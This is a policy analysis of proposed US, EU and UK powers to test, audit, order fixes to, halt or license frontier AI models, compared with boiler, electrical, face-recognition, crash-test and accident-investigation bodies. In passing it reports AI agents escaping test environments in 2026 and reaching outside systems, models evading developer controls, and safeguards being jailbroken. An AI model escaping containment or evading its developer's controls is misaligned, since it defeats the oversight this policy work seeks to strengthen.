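Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause doesn't remove powers that officials have under other laws, such as the power the Commerce Department used to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, and it doesn't bind Congress.

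The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said in early August that they had finished on time. The government didn't publish the result. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to UK AISI, which depends on early access to American models.

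Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which seems a fair description of its effect. A company isn't really volunteering for a test if it expects the government to delay its model when it refuses, and the administration did delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But a proper licensing law would also give companies written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The unpublished framework offers no public assurance of any of these.

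The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's control, because other agencies help to develop the benchmark, but they are all inside the government and the results are secret. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations, because these centers don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined. Both changes look easy to make. The test questions have to stay secret, but companies could know the general definition of a covered model without learning how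 to cheat.

### Mandatory access

The weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can decline it. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan that would make testing compulsory. Congress would first establish CAISI in law, fund it, let it hire faster and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough experts and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess each model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

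Publicity would put pressure on some companies. If CAISI reported that a model could help a novice make a pathogen and the developer released the model anyway, customers would ask why, and lawyers for any victims could use the report in court. The pressure would be weaker on a developer that thought it was about to lose a race with a competitor.

The plan makes an exception for delays. CAISI would have to finish each evaluation by a deadline set in law, and if it was late for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluation requirement would therefore bind companies only when CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models on time. A future Congress could gut the law without repealing it, by cutting CAISI's budget. But companies do need protection from an agency that stalls. One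 compromise would be to let the agency extend the deadline once, and only if its early results showed a serious danger.

OpenAI also proposes mandatory, regular technical assessments by private organizations that CAISI has certified. These would cover the use of powerful models inside the company and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether this work needs a new private industry. It says there are only about five frontier laboratories and that government testers might be faster and more independent. OpenAI has changed its position since 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

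The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a compulsory testing program in a different department, the Department of Energy. The department oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has the classified knowledge and secure buildings that some tests require. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code and model weights.

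The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered model without complying, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by ObjectSecurity, a security company. That is a thousand times New York's daily penalty for failing to register. But a developer complies by participating in the program, and the department couldn't reject a model for doing badly on the tests. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on what it had learned. The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The bill is best understood as a way to collect evidence before deciding on stronger powers. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan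 moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Mandatory audits

An audit law moves the work from public staff to private firms. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and OpenAI wants Congress to require them nationwide. These audits would mainly check whether a company has followed its own safety framework and the law.

Anthropic has proposed a system closer to testing in a confidential draft bill that it pitched to members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate each developer and its frontier models. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in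 the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

The rule on fees is too weak to secure honest reports, because an evaluator with a fixed fee this year still has a reason to please the client if it hopes for another contract next year. The Commerce Department could instead assign evaluators at random and pay them from a central fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Under the reporting deadline, an evaluator that discovered a serious danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it. It would be safer to start the 72 hours when the evaluator discovers the danger.

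### Corrective orders

Most problems that testers find call for a repair. A company whose safeguards fail against a new jailbreak can usually strengthen them in days or weeks, so banning the model would be disproportionate. UK AISI already gets such repairs by asking. A corrective order is useful when the company refuses or takes too long.

The European Commission has been able to give orders to developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. It can first request documents. If these aren't enough to tell whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists has warned of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other means. It can then require the developer to meet a duty it has neglected, reduce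 a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before issuing an order, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. If the company refuses access or disobeys an order, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

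This is probably the best-designed set of powers that any government has over frontier models, because it lets officials match the order to the fault and gives companies a chance to fix the problem first. But the powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how well they work. They may also miss an important part of the problem, because it is unclear how much the Commission could do about a dangerous model that a company used only inside its own laboratories. The AI Act mainly covers products on the European market, and it generally exempts research and testing before a model gets there. However, one of its recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties by themselves, says that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations.

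Britain has no comparable law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in vaguer terms in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, but has not introduced a bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has introduced a bill to create an AI authority, but bills without government support rarely become law.

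Supporters of a British statute want it to give UK AISI a legal right to examine models and to protect the institute from reorganization by future ministers. The main objection is that companies cooperate with the institute partly because it can't punish them, so if it became a regulator, their engineers might share less and their lawyers might attend more meetings. A company could also delay its launches in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU. These objections apply mostly to giving the institute the power to issue orders. Parliament could guarantee its access to models and its independence, and leave enforcement to another body.

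### Emergency halts

A halt stops people from using a particular model, or stops its developer from releasing it. It works quickly on a model that runs on the developer's servers, but does almost nothing about open weights that people have already downloaded.

Emergency shutdowns of AI models have support in both American parties. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). California's latest safety proposals also include emergency shutdowns (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short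 timelines*, 2026). People disagree about how great the danger must be to justify a shutdown and who should decide.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A judge in Washington, DC, would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). In effect, only the Commerce Department could start this process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

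Anthropic says that the draft would put into law its Advanced AI Framework, which it has promoted since June and modeled on aviation. But the draft reverses aviation law's burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to show that an AI model was dangerous.

This difference matters because tests of AI models are much better at proving danger than safety. A single success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it. But if the model fails all ten of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Bringing that upper limit down to 1 percent would take about 370 failures in a row. Running that many tests would be expensive for a company that had to prove its model safe, and it still wouldn't rule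 out success by a more skilled attacker.

Even a success might not satisfy Anthropic's test, which requires the risk to be imminent. An evaluation can show that a model can help make a biological weapon, but not that somebody is about to use it to make one. By the time officials had evidence of a plot, a halt could be too late. A judge might read "imminent" more broadly, but a legislature that wanted officials to act on evaluation results would do better to choose another word.

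Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This is plausible, since the government has already blocked models through export controls without meeting a test like the draft's. Those controls stopped Anthropic's own models, so the company has an obvious interest in a strict test, but that doesn't make the argument for one wrong. Officials who can halt a product on vague grounds can use the power against a company they dislike, and requiring a judge's approval gives some protection against that. A law could let officials halt a model for a few days on their own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

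The two companies' plans have different weaknesses. OpenAI would have the government test every leading model but not let it block any. Anthropic would let the government block a model in an extreme case but leave most of the testing to evaluators whom the developers may pay. Neither plan would let officials hold back a model because its developer hadn't shown that it was safe enough. Congress could combine OpenAI's government testing with a power to halt models at a lower threshold than Anthropic's, so that officials would have their own evidence to defend a halt.

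### Licensing before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, as part of a package. His office described the package as putting guardrails on frontier development, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Independent verification organizations would test each advanced model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve it before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

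The case for licensing is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither a corrective order nor a halt can bring them back, so officials have to act before publication. Licensing also gives the developer a reason to supply good evidence quickly, because it is waiting for a decision. Under the weaker powers, a developer gains little by helping officials find a reason to stop its product.

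But a license needs a standard of acceptable risk, and there is no agreed standard for frontier models. UK AISI has so far broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a regulator that demanded perfect safeguards would approve nothing. If the regulator accepted imperfect ones, it would have to decide how much resistance was enough, and there is not yet a scientific basis for that decision.

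Licensing at release also comes too late for some dangers. The agents that got out of test environments in 2026 reached other organizations' systems without a public launch. A developer may use its most capable model privately for months, and one that never sold the model would never have to apply for a license.

A House bill is meant to close this gap. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and have since produced a discussion draft. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models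 took against other people.

It would go further than licensing in one respect, by letting CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit the inputs to frontier model development, and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computation would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capability growth would be much harder, because measured growth depends on the choice of tests. CAISI and DeepSeek already disagree widely about how far V4 Pro lags behind American models, and a company facing a legal limit would have good reason to dispute the method.

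In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence outright instead of requiring approval for it (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Somebody would still have to test whether models were superintelligent, so a ban would need a technical agency as much as a licensing system would. Superintelligence would also be hard to define in law. If the definition were broad enough to cover models already in use, the government would have to ban products that people rely on or leave the law unenforced.

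### How the federal bills compare

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills. She and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act with four other members of Congress on July 23, 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that version would have let a cabinet secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

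Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised version on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal partner, Targeted News Service reported. The revision keeps outside testing and the power to block dangerous models. It treats recursive self-improvement as a new kind of catastrophic risk and lets states pass stronger laws, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could therefore block a dangerous model but would have no such standard to cite when explaining the decision to the developer.

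| Bill | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Department of Energy | No official, if the developer takes part; the law bars anyone who doesn't | Ban applies to deployment |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organizations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | July version allowed officials to suspend development |
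| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | The same kind of regulator, by withholding approval | Approval applies to release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Tests before internal deployment |

The SAFE AI draft fits the evidence best on who should test, because the most sensitive tests need deep access and sometimes classified knowledge. It is the only one of the three main frontier bills with support from both parties. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The word "immediate" could cause the same trouble as Anthropic's "imminent", but it matters less here because the Commerce Secretary could also block a model under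 the ordinary safety standards.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other duties would start only after 18 months. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held, models would be handling tasks about 14 times as long by the time the duties began. At the institute's earlier estimate of eight months, the tasks would be almost five times as long. An agency needs time to hire people and write standards, but it doesn't need 18 months to receive a model and run the tests it already has, so Congress could require access immediately and add the standards later. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department only 90 days to set up its program.

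The bills also disagree less than before about state laws. None of the three main frontier bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal law to replace at least some state rules on frontier safety. Senate negotiators wanted the same in September, and their draft would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A single national rule would save companies from satisfying several regulators. But it would be bad for the public if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, because Congress might not return to the subject for years.

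None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had passed House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would still need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans if every member voted. The strongest powers are therefore likely to pass only if Trump accepts them or many Republicans besides Maloy support the bill.

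### Could an agency use these powers well?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, is the best-known warning against rushing into strong powers. It examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had called for a national registry the year before, so the group wasn't opposed to all regulation.

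They argue that AI rules tend to go wrong in two ways. A rule can fail to address the harm that prompted it, which they call regulatory mismatch. It can also advance one public goal while undermining another, as when a safety rule reduces competition or privacy. They say every proposal must also answer three practical questions: who in government will enforce it, how to stop its scope from growing, and how to measure terms like "safe" so that an official can check them.

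Each of the four tools does badly on at least one of these counts. Disclosure is cheap, but it achieves little if nobody verifies what companies disclose. Registration lets officials see who is building models but doesn't make the models safer. Auditing can check companies' claims without a huge government staff, but auditors need access, independence and agreed standards. Licensing is the most demanding for the government, which must know what a safe model looks like before it can approve one. It also favors large companies, which can afford the process, over small firms and open-source developers. Guha and colleagues see more promise in reports of harmful incidents and in private audits under government oversight, because officials learn about the risks from both. They are wary of a single AI super-regulator, whose duties would overlap with those of existing agencies.

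Some of these objections are weaker now than in 2024. The federal bills cover a small number of frontier developers, so their scope is less likely to expand than that of a law covering every use of AI. Overlap is also less of a problem, since no existing agency is responsible for checking whether a general-purpose model can help with a biological attack. Testing has improved too. Evaluators can now show that a particular model can take over a simulated company network, and an official could present that evidence in court.

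The objection about standards still applies to licensing. Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability, which is the kind of evidence that corrective orders and halts rely on. A general licensing system would also need them to certify that a model lacks such abilities, which they can't yet do. Supporters of licensing can reply that an agency which waits for scientific agreement may wait until after a disaster, and that it would learn to write standards by judging real applications. That is a serious argument, but mandatory access would let the agency learn from the same models without holding up every release.

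Current proposals also contain regulatory mismatches. Executive Order 14409 covers testing for hacking but not for biological risks. Requiring a license at release would not have stopped agents from escaping test environments before release. A halt comes too late once a model's weights are published, so requiring approval before publication would fit that harm much better. The requirement could apply only to models that had shown specified dangerous abilities in the agency's tests, so most open-source developers would never need permission. But it would not bind developers outside the government's reach, such as Moonshot in Beijing.

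## What do measurement and standards bodies in other fields show?

Many older bodies resemble an agency that can test AI models but can't ban them. Engineering societies, laboratories and accident investigators have helped make boilers, wiring, cars and aircraft much safer without the power to take a product off the market. In most of these fields, though, someone who did have that power, or who stood to lose money, acted on their findings.

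### Steam boilers

A steam boiler explodes when the pressure inside exceeds what the metal can hold. More than 2,000 American boilers exploded between 1880 and 1890, according to JF Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), though this is a contractor's blog post and a weak source for the figure. Inspections were haphazard, and owners often turned up the pressure.

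In March 1905 a boiler explosion leveled the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. In response, the state appointed a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME is a professional body with no legal power over boiler makers. Its committee began work on a national code in 1911. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 pages (ASME).

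Much of the code was arithmetic that any inspector could check. The highest pressure it allowed in a cylindrical shell was:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

Here S is the strength of the steel in pounds per square inch, t is the thickness of the plate in inches, and E is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the plate's. R is the inside radius in inches, and F is a safety factor of 5. For a shell with a 30-inch radius, half-inch plates, steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, and joints 80 percent as strong as the plate, the pressure limit is (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (30 × 5), or about 147 pounds per square inch. In theory the shell would burst at five times that pressure, which left a wide margin for rust, poor steel and careless owners.

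The code was not binding until legislatures adopted it, as most US states and Canadian provinces eventually did. Several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia boiler engineer, accused the society of trying to sabotage companies, including his own (ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*). But manufacturers were starting to mass-produce boilers, and a company that sold in many states gained from a single standard. Insurers helped too. Since the 1860s, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had been inspecting the boilers it covered because it had to pay when one exploded.

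Deadly explosions became rare. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of chief inspectors, counted 127 deaths from boiler and pressure vessel accidents between 1992 and 2001, or about 13 a year. The Grover explosion alone killed more than four times that yearly average. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, credits codes and standards for the decline. They probably explain much of it, but steel also improved and factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, so it is hard to say how much.

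The comparison with AI is limited. ASME's engineers understood why boilers burst, but nobody has a comparable formula that turns a model's size or test scores into a safe limit on its use. The success also came from a voluntary standard combined with compulsory state inspection, so it is poor evidence that the standard would work alone.

### A public laboratory and a private one

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, in 1901. American manufacturers had been sending instruments to Germany and Britain for calibration because no laboratory at home could check them with authority. The bureau kept the official units of measurement, calibrated instruments against them and tested materials for other parts of government, but it didn't decide which products could be sold.

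Its early work on fire hoses shows how slowly a voluntary standard can spread. When fire destroyed more than 1,500 buildings in Baltimore in 1904, crews from other cities arrived with hoses that didn't fit the local hydrants. The bureau collected over 600 varieties of hose coupling, and the National Fire Protection Association adopted a standard one in 1905. But a city had to pay for new hydrants up front and would benefit only in a rare fire too big for its own crews. A century later, NIST researchers found that many of the largest cities still hadn't converted.

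The bureau's results could still hurt a company when other agencies used them. In the early 1950s its scientists found that AD-X2, a powder for reviving car batteries, did nothing useful, and the Post Office issued a fraud order against the maker. The Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, sided with the maker and forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign in 1953. After scientists protested, Weeks let him stay, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences upheld the tests. Any competent chemist could have repeated the tests with a few batteries. If a Commerce Secretary disputed a secret CAISI evaluation of a closed model, outsiders would find it much harder to show who was right.

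Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private company founded because insurers worried about electrical fires, earns its money from the manufacturers whose products it tests. A manufacturer submits a sample and pays a fee. If the sample meets a published standard, the manufacturer can put the UL mark on the product. Inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that the product still matches the sample.

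This is the same conflict of interest that spoiled the pollution audits in Gujarat, but UL had some protection from it. Insurers helped to finance the laboratory in its early years, and they wanted strict tests because they paid for fire damage. States and cities wrote electrical codes into law, and their inspectors looked for a recognized laboratory's mark, so a manufacturer couldn't easily sell a product without one.

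A determined manufacturer could still cheat. In 2005 a New Jersey court found that Federal Pacific Electric, whose circuit breakers were in millions of American homes, had knowingly sold breakers that it had not tested to the UL standards on their labels. An AI evaluator would need something like UL's factory visits, because the version of a model on sale may differ from the version it tested. It would need them more often than UL does, because developers update their models every few months or even weeks, while a toaster's design can stay the same for years.

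### NIST's face recognition tests

The closest precedent for CAISI's work comes from its parent agency, NIST, which has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Entry is free, voluntary and open to developers worldwide. A developer submits compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. NIST tests it on photographs the developer has never had, such as police mugshots, and publishes the scores under the developer's name. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation uses much the same design.

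The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a chosen cutoff. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. A higher cutoff produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) reported on 127 algorithms. To see how much the technology had improved, they also exactly repeated a 2013 test that searched for faces among mugshots of 1.6 million people.

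| Type of miss | Best algorithm, 2013 | Best algorithm, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| No match above a cutoff that allows one false alarm in 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The best face recognition algorithm of 2018 would fail to rank the right person first in about 2 of 1,000 searches, compared with 41 for the best of 2013. By 2018, at least 28 developers had overtaken the 2013 leader. But the worst algorithms missed more than half of the matches in some tests, which buyers would have had trouble learning from sales brochures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that error rates on a similar mugshot search fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025.

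NIST's tests probably caused only part of this improvement. Grother and colleagues attribute the gains before 2018 to deep neural networks, which replaced older methods. NIST had also measured progress between 2010 and 2013, when the leading developer, NEC, cut its misses by only about 30 percent and other active developers cut theirs by about 10 percent. Because NIST ran tests in both periods, testing can't explain why progress sped up.

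The tests helped buyers and developers see who had improved. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) relayed advice that organizations already using the technology consider new software or a new supplier. In 2018, developers received technical feedback between rounds and could submit better versions. NIST recorded that seven developers had dropped out by the third round and nine had joined, so a voluntary test can lose the companies buyers most need to know about. During the pandemic, developers began training their algorithms on masked faces, and errors on such faces fell by about a quarter on average (Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*). NIST was testing accuracy on masked faces, but this may not fully explain the improvement, because the companies' customers were also wearing masks.

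#### Error rates across demographic groups

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported much less flattering results. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. With good photographs from immigration files, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European faces. Some Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. Women had more false positives than men.

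*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that news outlets and activists had misread these results, because the best algorithms had very small gaps. The NIST report partly supports this, since some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. But owners of face recognition software don't necessarily have one of those algorithms, and newer data on a different task, comparing two photographs, show larger gaps even among the best algorithms. In March 2025, the top performer at this task wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 attempts, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. Such extreme ratios are unreliable because they come from small groups and a few mislabeled photographs can inflate them. Even so, the ten best algorithms averaged about 23 times as many false positives for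 West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.

Some developers changed their products in response to the tests. The Federation's researchers compared successive versions from leading companies and found that some had cut the gaps significantly within two or three years of their first evaluation. At other companies, the relative gap stayed the same or grew, even as total errors fell. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the researchers that NIST's evaluations had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups.

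NIST now keeps a public table of these gaps for each algorithm (NIST's *FRTE Demographics*), and companies use such results in their marketing. In 2022 Corsight AI promoted its algorithm as a leader in reducing bias, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. On NIST's leading measure, the false match rate for Corsight's worst-affected group was about 21 times the average across groups. That was better than many competitors, whose ratios reached more than 300, but still far from equal treatment.

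Accuracy improved across most of the industry, while the demographic gaps shrank only at some companies. This is probably because every customer wants accurate software, but the people harmed by false matches seldom choose the supplier. Public tests of AI models could likewise lead developers to compete harder on usefulness than on safeguards, and a high score on a hacking test might even attract customers.

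The tests also can't control how people use the software. NIST's large tests use fairly good photographs, whereas police often search with blurred stills from security cameras. By March 2026, the Federation had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors, mostly of Black people, and many of the known cases involved questionable police work. After staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid followed and searched customers because of bad matches, the Federal Trade Commission used its legal powers to bar the chain from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

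### Crash-test ratings

Ratings have had a clearer effect on cars than on face recognition. The US road safety agency began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s, from tests at 35 miles an hour when the legal standard required only 30. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995. Euro NCAP, a European program run by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, followed in 1997. None of these programs can ban a car, though governments set separate legal minimums.

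Euro NCAP's first results gave the Rover 100 a single star. Its sales collapsed, and Rover soon dropped the model. Manufacturers had complained that nobody could build a car good enough for four stars, but Volvo did so within months. Crash-test ratings also reflect real protection. IIHS researchers found that when another vehicle struck the driver's side, drivers of vehicles with a good side rating were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

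Some manufacturers designed their cars to pass the specific test. In 2012 IIHS added a crash in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and 8 of the first 11 cars did badly. Manufacturers soon improved their scores. But four years later, when the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did well. DeepSeek V4 Pro's much weaker results on CAISI's held-out benchmarks may reflect the same problem. Evaluators can reduce it by keeping some tests private and changing them often.

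Buyers also cared more about their own safety than about other people's. Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection from the start, but manufacturers improved it much more slowly than passenger protection. The European Union eventually set legal requirements for pedestrian protection, and in 2009 Euro NCAP made the pedestrian score count towards a car's overall rating. Businesses that buy AI models likewise have little reason to pay for other people's safety.

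### Accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States, determines their probable cause and recommends changes to regulators, companies and others. It can demand evidence but can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could judge the department's regulators. In January 2024, a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight because four bolts were missing. The board blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight of its workers, and faulted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for failing to catch the company's repeated problems.

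By the end of 2025, recipients had carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board had closed, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. During that year, the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. The rate has hardly moved in decades, staying between 80.5 and 82.5 percent from 1988 to 2008 in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*, although these figures look like running totals, which would make a single year's low rate hard to see.

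The 82 percent figure somewhat overstates the board's success because it leaves out open recommendations. At the end of 2025, the board was still waiting for an acceptable response to 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, including 60 to the FAA. The figure also counts a change to a manual the same as an expensive new safety system.

It doesn't measure speed either, and Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, notes that there is no standard for how quickly recipients should act. In March 2025, after a collision near Washington killed 67 people, the Transportation Secretary immediately followed urgent recommendations on separating helicopters from airliners. Railroads, by contrast, took half a century to adopt automatic systems for stopping trains. The board called for them after a 1969 collision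 in Connecticut, Congress required them in 2008 after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020.

An AI version of the NTSB looks practical. Agents can leave detailed records of their actions, so investigators could reconstruct the 2026 escapes from test environments much as they reconstruct a flight from its recorders. UK AISI investigated its own incident, and developers investigate theirs. An independent board would have less reason to be lenient, but it would need a legal right to the records. It would also lack a partner like the FAA, which can make airlines adopt the NTSB's recommendations. Its findings would become outdated sooner than the NTSB's, because a developer may replace a faulty model before the investigation ends.

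### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

These bodies worked best when they measured something stable, when buyers or insurers acted on the results, and when accidents were visible enough to sustain pressure for change. Frontier AI only partly meets each of these conditions.

| Field | What the body measures | Who acts on the results | How failures become visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Pressure and strength of metal | Insurers and state inspectors | Explosions |
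| Electrical goods | Performance in published safety tests | Insurers and local inspectors | Fires and shocks |
| Face recognition | Errors on withheld photographs | Buyers, mainly on accuracy | Wrongful arrests, if somebody traces the cause |
| Cars | Damage and likely injuries in a set crash | Car buyers and manufacturers | Road deaths |
| Transport accidents | The cause of each accident | Regulators and companies | Crashes |
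| Frontier AI | Skills and safeguards, with tests that soon go out of date | Some business customers and governments | Some incidents, often only if the developer reports them |

Inspectors can use the same pressure gauge for decades, and NIST learned a great deal by repeating its 2013 face test in 2018. Most tests of frontier models saturate too quickly for evaluators to reuse them this way. UK AISI's estimates of the length of task that models can complete stay useful for longer because the scale has no upper limit, but they still vary with the choice of tasks and with elicitation. They are good enough to track progress, but not to support a safety rating that means the same thing for years.

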